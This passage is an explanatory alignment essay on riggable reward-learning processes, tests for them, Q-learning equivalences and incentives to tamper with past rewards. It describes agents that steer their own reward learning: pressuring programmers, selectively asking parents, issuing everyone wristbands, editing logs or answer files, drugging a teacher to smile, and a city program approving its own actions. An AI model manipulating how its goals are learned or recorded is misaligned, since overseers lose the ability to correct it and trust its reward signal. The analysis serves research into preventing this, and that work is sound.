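These are equal exactly when P(BD) = P(DB). The process is therefore unriggable if all four worlds are equally likely or if the parents are certain to agree. But if the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out how fragile the equality P(BD) = P(DB) is when the parents might disagree. Suppose all four worlds are equally likely, and the child then finds the mother's diary and learns that she favours banking. Only BB and BD remain, at 1/2 each. Asking the mother now gives "banker" for certain, while asking the father gives it half the time. If the child could come across such a diary during the episode, the process was riggable all along, because the backward test includes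 the histories that follow the discovery. When the parents are certain to agree, the diary is harmless, since it changes the expected answer of both parents equally. (In that case the process has the stronger property of being uninfluenceable, which a later section covers.)

The test may still be needed when an agent appears to use ordinary Bayesian updating. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function that the machine does not know at first. Rohin Shah argued, in an exchange with Armstrong that appears in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, that an optimal policy in such a game does not rig the learning process relative to the game's prior. Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging when the prior and the updates concern things truly beyond the agent's influence. He worried about rules that only appear to meet this condition,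 such as starting at even odds between cake and death and then accepting whatever the programmer says.

The two positions are compatible. If the agent pressures the programmer into saying "death", the answer carries no information about what the programmer wants, so a correct Bayesian update would leave the odds at 50-50. The rule moves them to 100-0 anyway. The backward test detects this because the expected probability of "death" is 1 if the agent pressures the programmer and 1/2 if it doesn't.

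### How rigging shows up in behaviour

Suppose the robot already knows that the owner will answer "cook". If it cooks and stops immediately, its belief stays at 1/2 and the final-belief value is 0.45. If it cooks and then walks to the owner to hear the answer before stopping, the value is 0.80, so it makes the trip.

If the agent knows that the answer will be "wash", it does the opposite and stays away from the owner. Washing and then asking would give it 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. Staying away and doing both jobs gives it 0.60, because its final belief still gives half weight to the pizzas. The owner wants only washing, so by the owner's standard the episode is worth 0.35, whereas washing and stopping would have been worth 0.45.

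Armstrong and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in simulated agents. Their agent starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The banker function gives a reward of 10 for the money, the doctor function gives 1 for the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 per turn. The agent gives each function probability 1/2 until it asks a parent. They trained the agents 1,000 times in each setting with Q-learning, a standard method of estimating the value of actions by trial and error.

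When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent learned to visit the mother before collecting the money, and earned a total of 9.5. A comparison agent that treated the mother's answer as correct without having to hear it went straight to the money and earned 9.9.

When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. This was nominally worth 4.9, because the agent's belief was still evenly split, but it earned −0.1 under the doctor function. The comparison agent took the stethoscope and earned 0.9. The child in the earlier example had to ask one parent or the other, so it could not have steered the outcome here, but the simulated agent could by asking neither. A designer therefore has to repeat the test whenever the agent gains a new action.

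Rigging can also occur where nobody has set out to build a learning process. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks at the bar. At the door it can give a wristband, refuse one or check the person's ID, and human staff recheck one person in a hundred. A robot rewarded only for accurate wristbands gives them to people who look old enough. If it is rewarded only for serving drinks correctly, it serves people with wristbands and nobody else. But a robot that receives both rewards gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks, because the wristband determines which reward applies at the bar.

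A riggable process does not always cause visible trouble. Suppose the owner robot thinks "cook" has probability 0.6, while ρ stays at 1/2 until it asks. The process is riggable, since asking raises the expected probability of R_c by 0.1. But the robot's best plan is to do both jobs without asking, which is worth 0.60, while the best plan that includes asking is worth 0.55. It would also do both jobs under the repaired rule. Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell whether ρ is riggable from the combined reward that the agent maximises, so they judge the learning process rather than the agent's behaviour.

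### Sacrificing reward with certainty

The lever robot's best plan is worse than a simple alternative under both of its candidate reward functions:

| Plan | Under R_c | Under R_w | Final-belief value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, then visit the cooking lever | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Cook and stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The robot still prefers the first plan, because the lever replaces an even mixture of the two functions with R_c alone.

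Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. After a history h_t, a policy π sacrifices reward with certainty to another policy π′ if, according to every candidate reward function, every complete history that could follow under π′ earns more than every complete history that could follow under π. This definition is demanding, because it fails if even one candidate gives some possible history under π at least as much reward as some possible history under π′.

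Their Proposition 6 says that if a process is unriggable, the policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy π does sacrifice reward with certainty to π′ after h_t. For each candidate R, there is then a gap between the worst total that π′ could earn and the best total that π could earn. Choose a number g(R) inside each gap. Replacing every total by g(R) lowers the value of π′ and raises the value of π:

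V(h_t, π′) > E[ Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × g(R) | h_t, π′ ]

V(h_t, π) < E[ Σ_R ρ(R | h_T) × g(R) | h_t, π ]

The numbers g(R) do not depend on what happens in the episode, so the right-hand sides depend only on the expected final probabilities. For an unriggable process, the expected final probabilities equal the present ones under either policy. Both right-hand sides therefore equal Σ_R ρ(R | h_t) × g(R), and π′ has a higher value than π, which contradicts the assumption that π is best. For a riggable process, the two right-hand sides can differ, and the difference can outweigh the certain loss.

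The argument above requires the probabilities themselves to be independent of the policy. The 2020 paper requires this only of the expected reward function, so its proof has to extend g from the candidates to mixtures of them. This works with two candidates but can fail with more, because the same mixture may arise from different candidates that require different values of g.

Here is a case in which the proposition fails under the paper's weaker definition. An agent chooses left or right, and then sees a fair coin land. The table gives the total for each outcome under four candidate functions, and the last row gives the function that the agent learns:

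| | Left, heads | Left, tails | Right, heads | Right, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_1 | 0 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| R_2 | 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| R_3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| R_4 | 2 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Function learned | R_1 | R_2 | R_3 | R_4 |

In every column, R_1 + R_2 equals R_3 + R_4. The expected reward function is therefore the same whether the agent goes left or right, so the process is unriggable by the paper's definition. But going left always earns 0 under the function learned, and going right always earns 1, so the agent goes right. Each of the four functions gives more for any outcome on the left than for any on the right, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty. The backward test on probabilities detects the problem, because going left gives R_1 an expected probability of 1/2 and going right gives it 0. A designer with more than two candidate reward functions should therefore compare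 their probabilities as well as their weighted average.

Theorem 7 of the paper goes in the other direction, from rigging to sacrifice. A riggable process may behave well with one set of reward functions, so the theorem allows the designer to relabel them. Relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function so that any mixture of the old functions becomes the same mixture of the new ones, and it leaves the rest of ρ unchanged. A process is then riggable if and only if some relabelling makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. The "only if" part holds for any number of candidates under the paper's definition. The "if" part relies on Proposition 6, so it has the same gap when there are more than two candidates.

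To prove that rigging leads to sacrifice, Armstrong and colleagues take the longest history after which two policies still lead to different expected reward functions. The two policies must choose different actions, a and a′, at that point, because otherwise the difference would also appear after some longer history. The new reward functions all give exactly 1 more reward for a′ than for a. They also differ so much from one another that the agent gains more by choosing a to steer the belief than the 1 it gives up.

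The owner robot with p = 0.6 shows how this works. Let the episode last two moves, and suppose the robot has gone east and now stands next to its owner. It can ask, which gives an expected probability of 0.6 for the first function, or turn back, which leaves that probability at 0.5. Replace R_c and R_w with these functions, which pay nothing for any other way of spending the two moves:

| | Ask | Turn back |
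|---|---|---|
| Replacement for R_c | 9 | 10 |
| Replacement for R_w | −11 | −10 |

The expected reward is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−11) = 1 for asking and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 for turning back. The robot therefore asks, although both functions give 1 more for turning back. For either action, one function gives 20 more than the other, so raising the expected belief in the higher one by 0.1 adds 2 to the expected reward, twice what the robot loses by asking.

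## Why a process that passes matches a fixed reward function

Suppose the owner robot cooks the pizzas, walks to its owner, hears the answer and stops. Under the final-belief rule, the episode is worth 0.80 if the owner wants cooking and −0.20 if the owner wants washing, so the robot expects 0.30. The step-by-step rule also gives 0.30, because the pizzas count for 0.50 (the robot was undecided when it cooked them) and four active turns subtract 0.20. If the lever robot walks the same route, the step-by-step rule again gives 0.30, but the final-belief rule gives 0.80 because the lever is certain to select R_c.

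The owner robot's two figures agree because its learning process is unriggable. *Reward function learning* outlines a proof that, for any unriggable process, the two rules give every policy the same value at the start of the episode. An agent that maximises V therefore behaves exactly like an agent with one fixed reward function, the belief-weighted reward R^ρ.

### The theorem

As defined earlier, the belief-weighted reward is

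R^ρ(h_k) = Σ_R ρ(R | h_k) × R(h_k)

and V_step is its expected total over the whole episode. If ρ is unriggable, then for every policy π and every history h_t that can occur under π,

V(h_t, π) = V_step(h_t, π) + C(h_t)

C(h_t) = Σ_k Σ_R [ρ(R | h_t) − ρ(R | h_k)] × R(h_k), with k running from 1 to t

At the start, t is 0, so the sum has no terms and the two values are equal. Later, C(h_t) can be positive or negative, but it depends only on the agent's past rewards and beliefs, so no future action can change it. The policy with the highest V from h_t onward therefore also has the highest V_step.

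### The proof

V is the expected value of a sum of terms ρ(R | h_T) × R(h_k), one for each pair of a candidate R and a step k. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so we can consider each term separately.

1. *Future steps (k > t).* From h_t, the agent may reach any of several histories h_k. Average first over the endings that could follow each h_k, and then over the possible h_k:

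   E[ ρ(R | h_T) × R(h_k) | h_t, π ] = E[ E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_k, π ] × R(h_k) | h_t, π ]

   R(h_k) can stand outside the inner average because it depends only on h_k.

2. Since ρ is unriggable, the expected final belief at h_k equals the belief at h_k. The inner average is therefore ρ(R | h_k), and the whole expression becomes

   E[ ρ(R | h_k) × R(h_k) | h_t, π ]

   This is the corresponding term of V_step, so future steps contribute the same amount to both values.

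3. *Past steps (k ≤ t).* Here R(h_k) is already a known number, and only the final belief is uncertain. Its expected value is the present belief, so the term in V is ρ(R | h_t) × R(h_k).

4. V_step scores the same past step by the belief at the time, which gives ρ(R | h_k) × R(h_k). Subtracting this from the term in V leaves [ρ(R | h_t) − ρ(R | h_k)] × R(h_k). Adding up these differences over all candidates and all past steps gives C(h_t).

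The post's appendix uses the same argument. It is meant to show that the two values are equal, but its last step leaves a difference in the past terms, so the values are guaranteed to be equal only at the start.

The proof uses only the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. It therefore also holds under the weaker definition of "unriggable" that Armstrong and colleagues use, even with more than two candidates, where their no-sacrifice result can fail. In the four-function example from the previous section, the matching fixed function gives a reward of 0 for going left and 1 for going right.

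### The two robots compared

Let both robots cook the pizzas and return to the centre. The table gives the value of the whole episode for three ways of continuing:

| Next moves | Lever robot, V | Lever robot, V_step | Owner robot, V | Owner robot, V_step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, east, wall | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| South, wall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| South, north, west, wall | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

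The owner robot's belief has not changed yet, so C is 0 and its two columns match. For the lever robot, the gap between V and V_step is 0.50, 0 or −0.25, depending on what it does next. V is highest in the first row, while V_step is highest in the second.

The constant becomes visible once the owner robot gets an answer. Suppose it walks on to its owner and hears "wash". R_c and R_w disagree about only one past step, the cooking, which is worth 0.95 under R_c and −0.05 under R_w. So

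C = (0 − 1/2) × 0.95 + (1 − 1/2) × (−0.05) = −0.50

If the robot stops there, V is −0.20 and V_step is 0.30. If it walks back and washes the mud, V is 0.15 and V_step is 0.65. Washing raises both values by 0.35, so the robot washes under both rules.

### What each condition contributes

Under the Bayesian condition, we can replace the expected final belief with the present one. The lever rule violates this condition, so R^ρ is still a single fixed function for the lever robot, but its expected total is not V.

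Independence of policy is what makes R^ρ a single function. Consider the rewritten lever rule ρ′ from the previous section, which already assigns R_c probability 1 if the robot's policy leads to the cooking lever. This rule is Bayesian, so the proof works for each policy separately, and V equals V_step at the start. But the belief-weighted reward now changes with the policy:

| Policy | Reward for cooking on the first move | Total |
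|---|---|---|
| Cook, then visit the cooking lever | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Cook and stop | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cook, then visit the washing lever | −0.05 | −0.15 |

Under these policies, the robot cooks the same pizzas on the same move but earns three different rewards, so when it compares the policies, it is also comparing three reward functions.

*Reward function learning* claims that the difference is constant for every Bayesian process. With ρ′, however, C depends on the policy as well as the history. Suppose two robots have cooked, returned to the centre and moved one square east towards the cooking lever. C is 0 for a robot that meant to go there all along, but 0.50 for one that chose between the two levers at random when it stood in the centre, because the second robot's belief in R_c has since risen from 1/2 to 1. The claim holds only if both conditions are met or the policy stays the same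 throughout.

The designer also has to get the early beliefs right, because R^ρ depends on them, although V does not. If the designer gave R_c a probability of 0.9 after the first move, even though its expected final probability was 1/2, R^ρ would give a reward of 0.85 for cooking on that move. The final-belief value of cooking and stopping is only 0.45.

### A fixed function that depends on the belief

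A designer can write out the whole of R^ρ before the owner robot moves:

| Step | Before asking | After "cook" | After "wash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook both pizzas | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Wash the mud | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Any other active turn | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

This table does not change during the episode. An answer from the owner only moves the robot from one column to another. In this sense R^ρ is fixed, although the same job can earn different amounts at different times.

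The idea of rewarding an agent according to its belief is older than the work on learned rewards. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, study agents that cannot see their whole situation. A robot in an office building, for example, may be unable to tell two corridors apart. It keeps a belief b(s), the probability that it is in situation s, and updates this belief after every action and observation. They define the reward for taking action a with belief b as

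r(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) × R(s, a)

They admit that this may look strange, because the agent seems to earn reward "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that if the agent has a correct model of the world, b(s) is the true probability of being in s, so r(b, a) is the true expected reward. The belief also contains everything in the agent's past that is relevant to its present situation. An agent that acts optimally on its beliefs therefore acts optimally in the original problem.

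The owner robot fits this scheme if we count the owner's wish as part of the situation. The reward in each situation is then R_c or R_w, whichever the owner wants, and r(b, a) is the same as R^ρ.

### Why a fixed function can make an agent ask

R^ρ contains no bonus for gathering information, but it can still make a question worth asking. Let q be the robot's probability for R_c. Three simple plans have these values:

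- cook and stop: q − 0.05
- wash and stop: 0.45 − 0.5q
- do both jobs: 0.35 + 0.5q

At q = 1/2, doing both jobs is best and gives 0.60. If the robot knew the owner's wish without having to ask, it would get 0.95 or 0.45 with equal probability, an average of 0.70, which is 0.10 more. Going to ask and coming back takes four turns and reduces the reward by 0.20, so the robot should do both jobs without asking. *Reward function learning* gives asking first as the optimal policy here, but under the post's own rewards, asking first yields only 0.50.

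If the robot has time for only one of the jobs, the answer is worth 0.25 and the trip pays for itself.

Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best achievable value always has this shape. Each plan's value is a straight line in the belief, and the agent can choose whichever line is highest, so the resulting curve bends upward towards certainty. A free answer therefore cannot lower the expected value, as long as the possible beliefs after the answer average out to the belief before it. The lever robot's belief does not average out in this way, and the robot goes to whichever end of the curve is higher.

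### Correct beliefs that an agent can still steer

The belief-state result and Armstrong's theorem come apart when an agent can change the thing that its belief is about.

Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent cannot tell the other three squares apart, and it starts in one of them with equal probability. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and the agent stays where it is if it hits a wall. After one move, the agent is in the fourth square with probability 0.30 if it tried to go east and about 0.03 if it tried to go west.

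The agent's belief is correct in both cases, because the move changes where the agent is. But the agent's action also shifts the expected belief. If the square where the agent ended the episode determined which reward function was correct, the learning process would be riggable, even though every update followed Bayes' rule.

We can describe the lever robot in the same way by treating the lever setting as part of its situation. Suppose a coin toss determines the initial setting, and at each step the robot receives the reward given by the function then in force. R^ρ is the true expected reward for this robot, and the 1.05 it gets by visiting both levers is a genuine total, but that total still differs from the final-belief value. The result of Kaelbling and colleagues justifies R^ρ as the expected reward at each step. Armstrong's two conditions are needed to make the expected total of R^ρ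 equal to V.

### Averaging once or at every step

The case is simpler when an agent will learn nothing more about its reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), consider a program that watches an expert, infers a probability distribution over the expert's possible reward functions, and then must choose its own policy. They prove that the best policy for the average reward function also has the highest expected value over the distribution.

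The proof rests on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards in different states. The weight of each state reflects how often, and how soon, the policy visits it. These weights depend on the policy but not on the reward function. Averaging the reward functions first and then working out the value therefore gives the same result as working out the value under each function and then averaging. (Ramachandran and Amir also state the result as a minimum of expected loss for every norm, but the argument establishes this only for the norm that adds up the losses over states.)

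If ρ(R | h) equals ρ(R | h_0) after every history h, the process is unriggable because its distribution over reward functions never changes. R^ρ is then the average of the candidate reward functions with constant weights.

Constant weights are not enough for an agent that can still learn, because they give it no reason to ask questions. R^ρ averages again at each step, using the robot's belief at that step, so it accounts for what the robot will know when it does the job. An agent that applied Ramachandran and Amir's theorem again at every step, but ignored what it might learn later, would be following the current-belief rule.

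### Q-learning with a learned reward

The equivalence has a practical consequence for training. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. This is the total reward still to come if the agent takes a in s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, the method moves the estimate towards

r + the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

where r is the reward for the step and s′ is the new situation. Q-learning never looks back over the whole episode, so it needs the correct r straight away.

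*Reward function learning* points out that this is a problem if the designer wants the agent to maximise V. When the lever robot cooks, its belief at that moment gives a reward of 0.45. If the robot later visits the cooking lever, V counts the same step as 0.95. Armstrong concludes that such an agent can learn by Monte Carlo methods, which wait until the episode ends and use the total, but not by Q-learning or the similar algorithm Sarsa.

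If the designer gives the lever robot R^ρ as its reward anyway, Q-learning will train it to maximise V_step. It will learn the nine-turn tour of both levers, which has a value of at most 0.55 under V.

When the process is unriggable, maximising V_step also maximises V, so Q-learning can use R^ρ. The situation s must then include the agent's belief, because otherwise one table entry would cover both cooking before the owner has spoken, which earns 0.45, and cooking after the owner has said "wash", which earns −0.05. The owner robot can have three beliefs, so its 36 combinations of position, pizzas and mud become 108, plus one situation for "episode over". In other problems, s must also include anything else the agent knows that helps predict how its belief will change.

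Suppose the owner robot is next to its owner and has not yet done either job. Moving east to ask gives a reward of −0.05. The best continuation then adds 0.85 after "cook" or 0.35 after "wash". The estimate for asking therefore approaches −0.05 + 1/2 × 0.85 + 1/2 × 0.35 = 0.55. The robot never has to revise the reward for an earlier step.

Armstrong and colleagues trained their simulated career-seekers in this way, with the belief as part of the situation. The agents chose a random action one time in ten, and they changed each estimate less the more often they had already updated it. In one setting, the parents always agreed and were equally likely to favour either career. The agent learned to ask the father, who was closer, and then follow his answer. This was worth 9.7 or 0.7 depending on the answer, an average of 5.2, whereas taking the money without asking would have been worth 4.9.

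Q-learning averages over the training episodes, so the process has to pass the test for the frequencies in those episodes. Suppose the owner wants cooking in six training episodes out of ten, but ρ starts at 1/2. If the robot cooks and then asks, the final-belief value averages 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × (−0.20) = 0.40, while R^ρ still gives 0.30. A real owner has one particular wish that does not vary at random between episodes, so the designer would need a simulation that draws a new wish each time, with the same odds as ρ.

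A riggable process stays riggable even if we count the agent's beliefs about the reward as part of the situation. A reader commenting under *Reward function learning* suggested treating them as a part that the agent knows with certainty. Armstrong replied that a prior with an update rule "is just another ρ" and might have the same faults as any other. The reader then proposed adding conservation of expected evidence, which is Armstrong's own condition.

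There is also a way to maximise V by Q-learning when the process is riggable, although Armstrong's post does not consider it. Let

S(h_t) = Σ_R ρ(R | h_t) × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_t))

S(h_t) is the total so far, scored by the present belief. If the designer gives the agent a reward of S(h_t) − S(h_{t−1}) at each step, the rewards add up to S(h_T), the final-belief total. The lever robot gets 0.45 for cooking, −0.05 for each of the next two moves, and 0.45 for stepping onto the cooking lever. The last reward is the usual −0.05 plus an extra credit of 0.50 for the pizzas it cooked earlier. The rewards add up to 0.80, the final-belief total. However, the situation must now include a running total for each candidate reward function. For an unriggable process, the extra credit averages zero whatever the agent does, so the designer can leave it out and use R^ρ.

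### Why a match does not show that a process is unriggable

Every agent that maximises V matches some fixed reward function, whatever its learning process ρ, riggable or not. That function is the final-belief score of a complete history, written G(h_T) earlier. A designer can calculate it for every complete history before the episode starts, and V is its expected value by definition. Armstrong and colleagues write their value function in this form, which is why we cannot tell from the combined reward whether the learning process behind it is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a companion post to the 2020 paper, describes functions of complete histories as the most general format, because any step-by-step reward function becomes one when we add up its rewards. We can also turn G into a step-by-step reward function by giving zero reward before step T and a reward of G(h_T) at step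 T.

So the lever robot behaves like a robot with a fixed reward function that assigns 0.45 to cooking and stopping, and 0.80 to cooking and then visiting the far east square. The theorem is informative because it identifies a particular function, R^ρ, which scores each step using the agent's belief at that step and can be computed without waiting for the episode to end.

A process can match R^ρ and still be riggable. Suppose R_c and R_w give reward for the pizzas and the mud only at step T. The belief at that step is the final belief, so V and V_step agree for any ρ. (The time penalties are the same under both functions, so they don't affect this.) The lever robot still cooks and then goes to the cooking lever, and this plan's value is now 0.80 under both rules.

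In the career experiments too, the banker and doctor functions disagree only about the last step, because an episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope. This explains why Q-learning could find the best policy, such as visiting the mother before taking the money, even in the riggable settings.

An agent can also rig its learning process before it has earned any reward. Suppose going north on the first move makes R_c permanently correct, and any other first move makes R_w permanently correct. R^ρ scores the first step using the new belief, which never changes after that. V and V_step therefore agree for every policy, whatever the two reward functions are, even though the robot chose which one is correct.

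A more limited converse does hold. Suppose V and V_step agree at the start for every policy and for every set of reward functions that the designer could attach to the candidates. Let one candidate R pay 1 at a single history h_k and nothing anywhere else, and let the other candidates pay nothing at all. The two values can agree only if

E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_k, π ] = ρ(R | h_k)

for every policy π that can reach h_k. Repeating this for every candidate and every history shows that no action after the first one can shift the expected belief. The argument does not cover the first action, because no reward comes before it.

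A match also doesn't show that the fixed function is good. A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. Suppose ρ gives this function probability 1 after every history. The process is unriggable because the probabilities it assigns never change, and R^ρ is the measure of smiling. The agent then has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling, just as it would if a designer had written that reward function by hand.

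## Checking the incentive to change past rewards

Once the lever robot has cooked the pizzas, it can raise its total without doing any more work. It walks to the far east square and the lever makes R_c certain, so the pizzas count for 1 instead of 0.5. *Reward function learning* says that these last moves earn nothing themselves and only "justify" the first one.

Re-scoring happens when a change in the learned reward function changes the credit for steps the agent has already taken. It can happen to any agent that maximises the final-belief value V and learns something new, including the owner robot. A designer needs to know whether the agent can expect to gain from re-scoring.

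### The same walk for two robots

In this example, both robots go north and cook on their first move, and R_c and R_w each have probability 1/2. The table splits V into the expected score of the cooking move and the reward for everything after it.

| Robot | Next moves | Cooking move | Later moves | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | Wall | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Lever | South, east, east, wall | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.80 |
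| Lever | South, west, wall | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Owner | Wall | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Owner | South, east, east, wall | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.30 |

The lever robot gains 0.35 by walking to the cooking lever instead of stopping. It gets 0.50 more for the pizzas and loses 0.15 for the three extra turns. The owner robot loses 0.15 on the same walk, all of it for the extra turns. The score of the cooking move rises to 0.95 if the owner says "cook" and falls to −0.05 if the owner says "wash". The average is 0.45, which the robot already had.

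The owner robot may still have a reason to visit its owner, but that reason comes from work it has not yet done. If it washes the mud whenever the answer is "wash", the expected value of the visit rises from 0.30 to 0.475, which is slightly more than the value of stopping at once. The expected score of the cooking move is still 0.45.

### What an action can do to the score of the past

Write A_R for the total that a candidate R gives to the steps already taken:

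A_R = R(h_1) + … + R(h_t)

The part of V that comes from those steps is then

Past(h_t, π) = Σ_R E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π ] × A_R

If ρ is unriggable, the expected final belief equals the present belief under every policy, as in the proof of the equivalence, so

Past(h_t, π) = Σ_R ρ(R | h_t) × A_R

π no longer appears, so nothing the agent does next can change the expected score of its past. *Reward function learning* calls such an agent indifferent to past rewards. The score itself may still jump when the agent learns something, as it does when the owner answers.

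For a riggable process, the difference between two policies π and π′ shows how much the agent can gain from its past:

Past(h_t, π) − Past(h_t, π′) = Σ_R ( E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π ] − E[ ρ(R | h_T) | h_t, π′ ] ) × A_R

With two candidate reward functions, R_c and R_w, the gain from changing past rewards is the shift in the expected probability of R_c multiplied by their difference in past reward. Visiting the cooking lever shifts the probability by 1/2. The two functions' rewards for the cooking move differ by 0.95 − (−0.05) = 1, so the gain is 0.50 before subtracting the reward lost by walking to the lever.

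If the robot visits the lever before doing either job, its past reward doesn't change, because both reward functions have subtracted the same time penalty so far. The robot still influences its future reward, a separate problem that a later section covers.

A small shift in probability can add a lot to V if the agent has acted for a long time while uncertain about its reward function. Suppose the kitchen kept refilling and the robot had cooked a hundred pairs of pizzas while R_c and R_w were still equally likely. The past rewards under R_c and R_w would then differ by 100. An action that raised the expected probability of R_c by only 0.01 would add 1 to V, enough to offset the reward lost over twenty turns. A slightly riggable process that is harmless in a short episode may therefore cause trouble in a long one.

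### Why watching one run is not enough

Logging the credit for each step and checking whether it changes later can give both false positives and false negatives when testing for the incentive. In one false positive, the owner robot's credit for cooking changes by 0.50 whenever it asks, although the robot has no incentive to re-score.

The opposite error occurs with the rewritten lever rule ρ′, under which the robot's early belief already reflects where its policy will take it. If the robot intends to visit the cooking lever, its cooking move scores 0.95 immediately, and the log never shows a change. But the robot still walks to the lever to gain the 0.35, because its belief would have stayed at 1/2 if its policy had been to stop at once. To find the incentive, a designer has to compare different actions after the same history.

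*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies people whose reward functions change over time, and it defines a broader incentive. Under its definition, an objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy for that objective changes the probabilities of the different ways the reward function could develop, compared with doing nothing.

If we treat the lever setting as the reward function, this definition applies to the lever robot under V. It also applies to the nine-turn tour of both levers under the step-by-step rule, where the robot changes its reward function twice but never re-scores a past step. To check for re-scoring specifically, a designer has to calculate the past term separately.

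The career experiments by Armstrong and colleagues don't provide evidence about re-scoring either. The two career reward functions differ only on the last step of an episode, so the agent can influence which one applies, but this can't change the reward for any earlier step.

### What indifference to the past assumes

The derivation assumes that the agent can add to its history but never change an earlier entry, which is why A_R is a fixed number. A real robot's reward program, however, reads logs and camera images, which can be wrong.

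The agent must also maximise an expected value. Visiting the owner replaces a cooking score of 0.45 with an even chance of 0.95 or −0.05. The average is still 0.45, but an agent that cares about risk would not treat the two options as equal. The next section compares the totals on single runs.

Finally, the agent's own probabilities must match those for which the designer tested ρ. Suppose ρ stays at 1/2 until the owner answers, but the robot believes that the owner will say "cook" with probability p. If the robot walks to the owner after cooking, the expected score of the cooking move is

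p × 0.95 + (1 − p) × (−0.05) = p − 0.05

Stopping leaves it at 0.45, and the walk costs 0.15. Compared with stopping, the walk therefore changes V by

(p − 0.05) − 0.45 − 0.15 = p − 0.65

At p = 1/2 this is the loss of 0.15 from before. If the robot is certain the owner will say "cook", it is a gain of 0.35, the same as for the lever robot, so the robot makes the trip even though it learns nothing from it.

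A reader commenting on *Reward function learning* objected that a question has little value to an agent that can already predict the answer. Armstrong replied that this is the entire problem if the designer programmed asking as an endorsement of a course of action, rather than a way to get information the agent needs.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) connects the problem to systems with two sets of beliefs. One component predicts the world, and another, the reward predictor, infers the reward function from people's data. Everitt and Hutter's later work on reward tampering supersedes this technical report. If the agent uses the same beliefs for both tasks, data it can foresee with certainty doesn't change its beliefs about its reward. If the reward predictor is separate and more naive, the agent may foresee what the predictor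 will learn and plan to give it favourable data. In the kitchen example, p is the agent's belief and 1/2 is the reward predictor's.

Merging the two beliefs restores the original result. If ρ starts at p = 1, the cooking move scores 0.95 as soon as the robot makes it. Stopping is then worth 0.95 and walking to the owner is worth 0.80, so walking is again worth 0.15 less than stopping.

When a designer cannot merge them, Everitt and Hutter suggest filtering policies. The agent may follow a policy only if, for every candidate, it expects the reward predictor's later belief to equal the predictor's present belief. All permitted policies then give the past the same expected score, by the formula for Past(h_t, π).

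The filter can be too strict. A robot that is sure its owner wants cooking is not allowed to ask, because it knows which way the answer would move ρ. Without the answer, ρ stays at 1/2, so the robot also washes the mud, even though it knows the owner does not want that. Everitt and Hutter add that if the agent can predict everything the reward predictor will learn, there may be no policy that passes the filter. They suggest comparing the expected belief with the one a default policy would produce, instead of with the present belief.

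### Three kinds of tampering with past reward

The word "tampering" can refer to several ways of changing a past reward:

- *Re-scoring through learning.* The agent changes which reward function it will take to be correct, and the new function gives the same past a different score.
- *Altering records.* The agent changes the stored account of what happened, so that the same reward function gives it a different score.
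- *Interfering with delivery.* The agent changes the device or variable that carries the reward, whatever the reward function and the records would imply.

The result about unriggable processes covers only re-scoring through learning.

Suppose the reward program counts cooked pizzas from a log, and the robot can use a terminal in the pizza room to change the entry from two to four. The change adds 1 to the score under R_c and nothing under R_w, and it takes one turn, which lowers the score by 0.05. If the owner robot considers R_c and R_w equally likely, its expected gain is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. Its belief about the owner's wish stays at 1/2, so the learning process still passes the test. A robot with R_c as its fixed reward function would gain more, 0.95, so learning doesn't cause the incentive to change the log.

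If ρ reads the owner's answer from a log file, however, the robot could change the learned reward function by changing "wash" to "cook" in that file. The backward test detects this as long as the designer lists editing the file among the robot's possible actions. Armstrong's companion post, *Reward function learning: the value function*, describes the general danger as a move from looking up what is right on a read-only list to looking it up on a read-write list. He warns that a read-only list can easily become a read-write one as the agent becomes more powerful.

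Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical city that puts a program in charge of its water, traffic and public funds. The program learns from residents' feedback on a website. It discovers that it can submit unlimited preferences itself, and soon it approves all of its own actions. This corrupts its training data, so a test of its learning process could reveal the problem.

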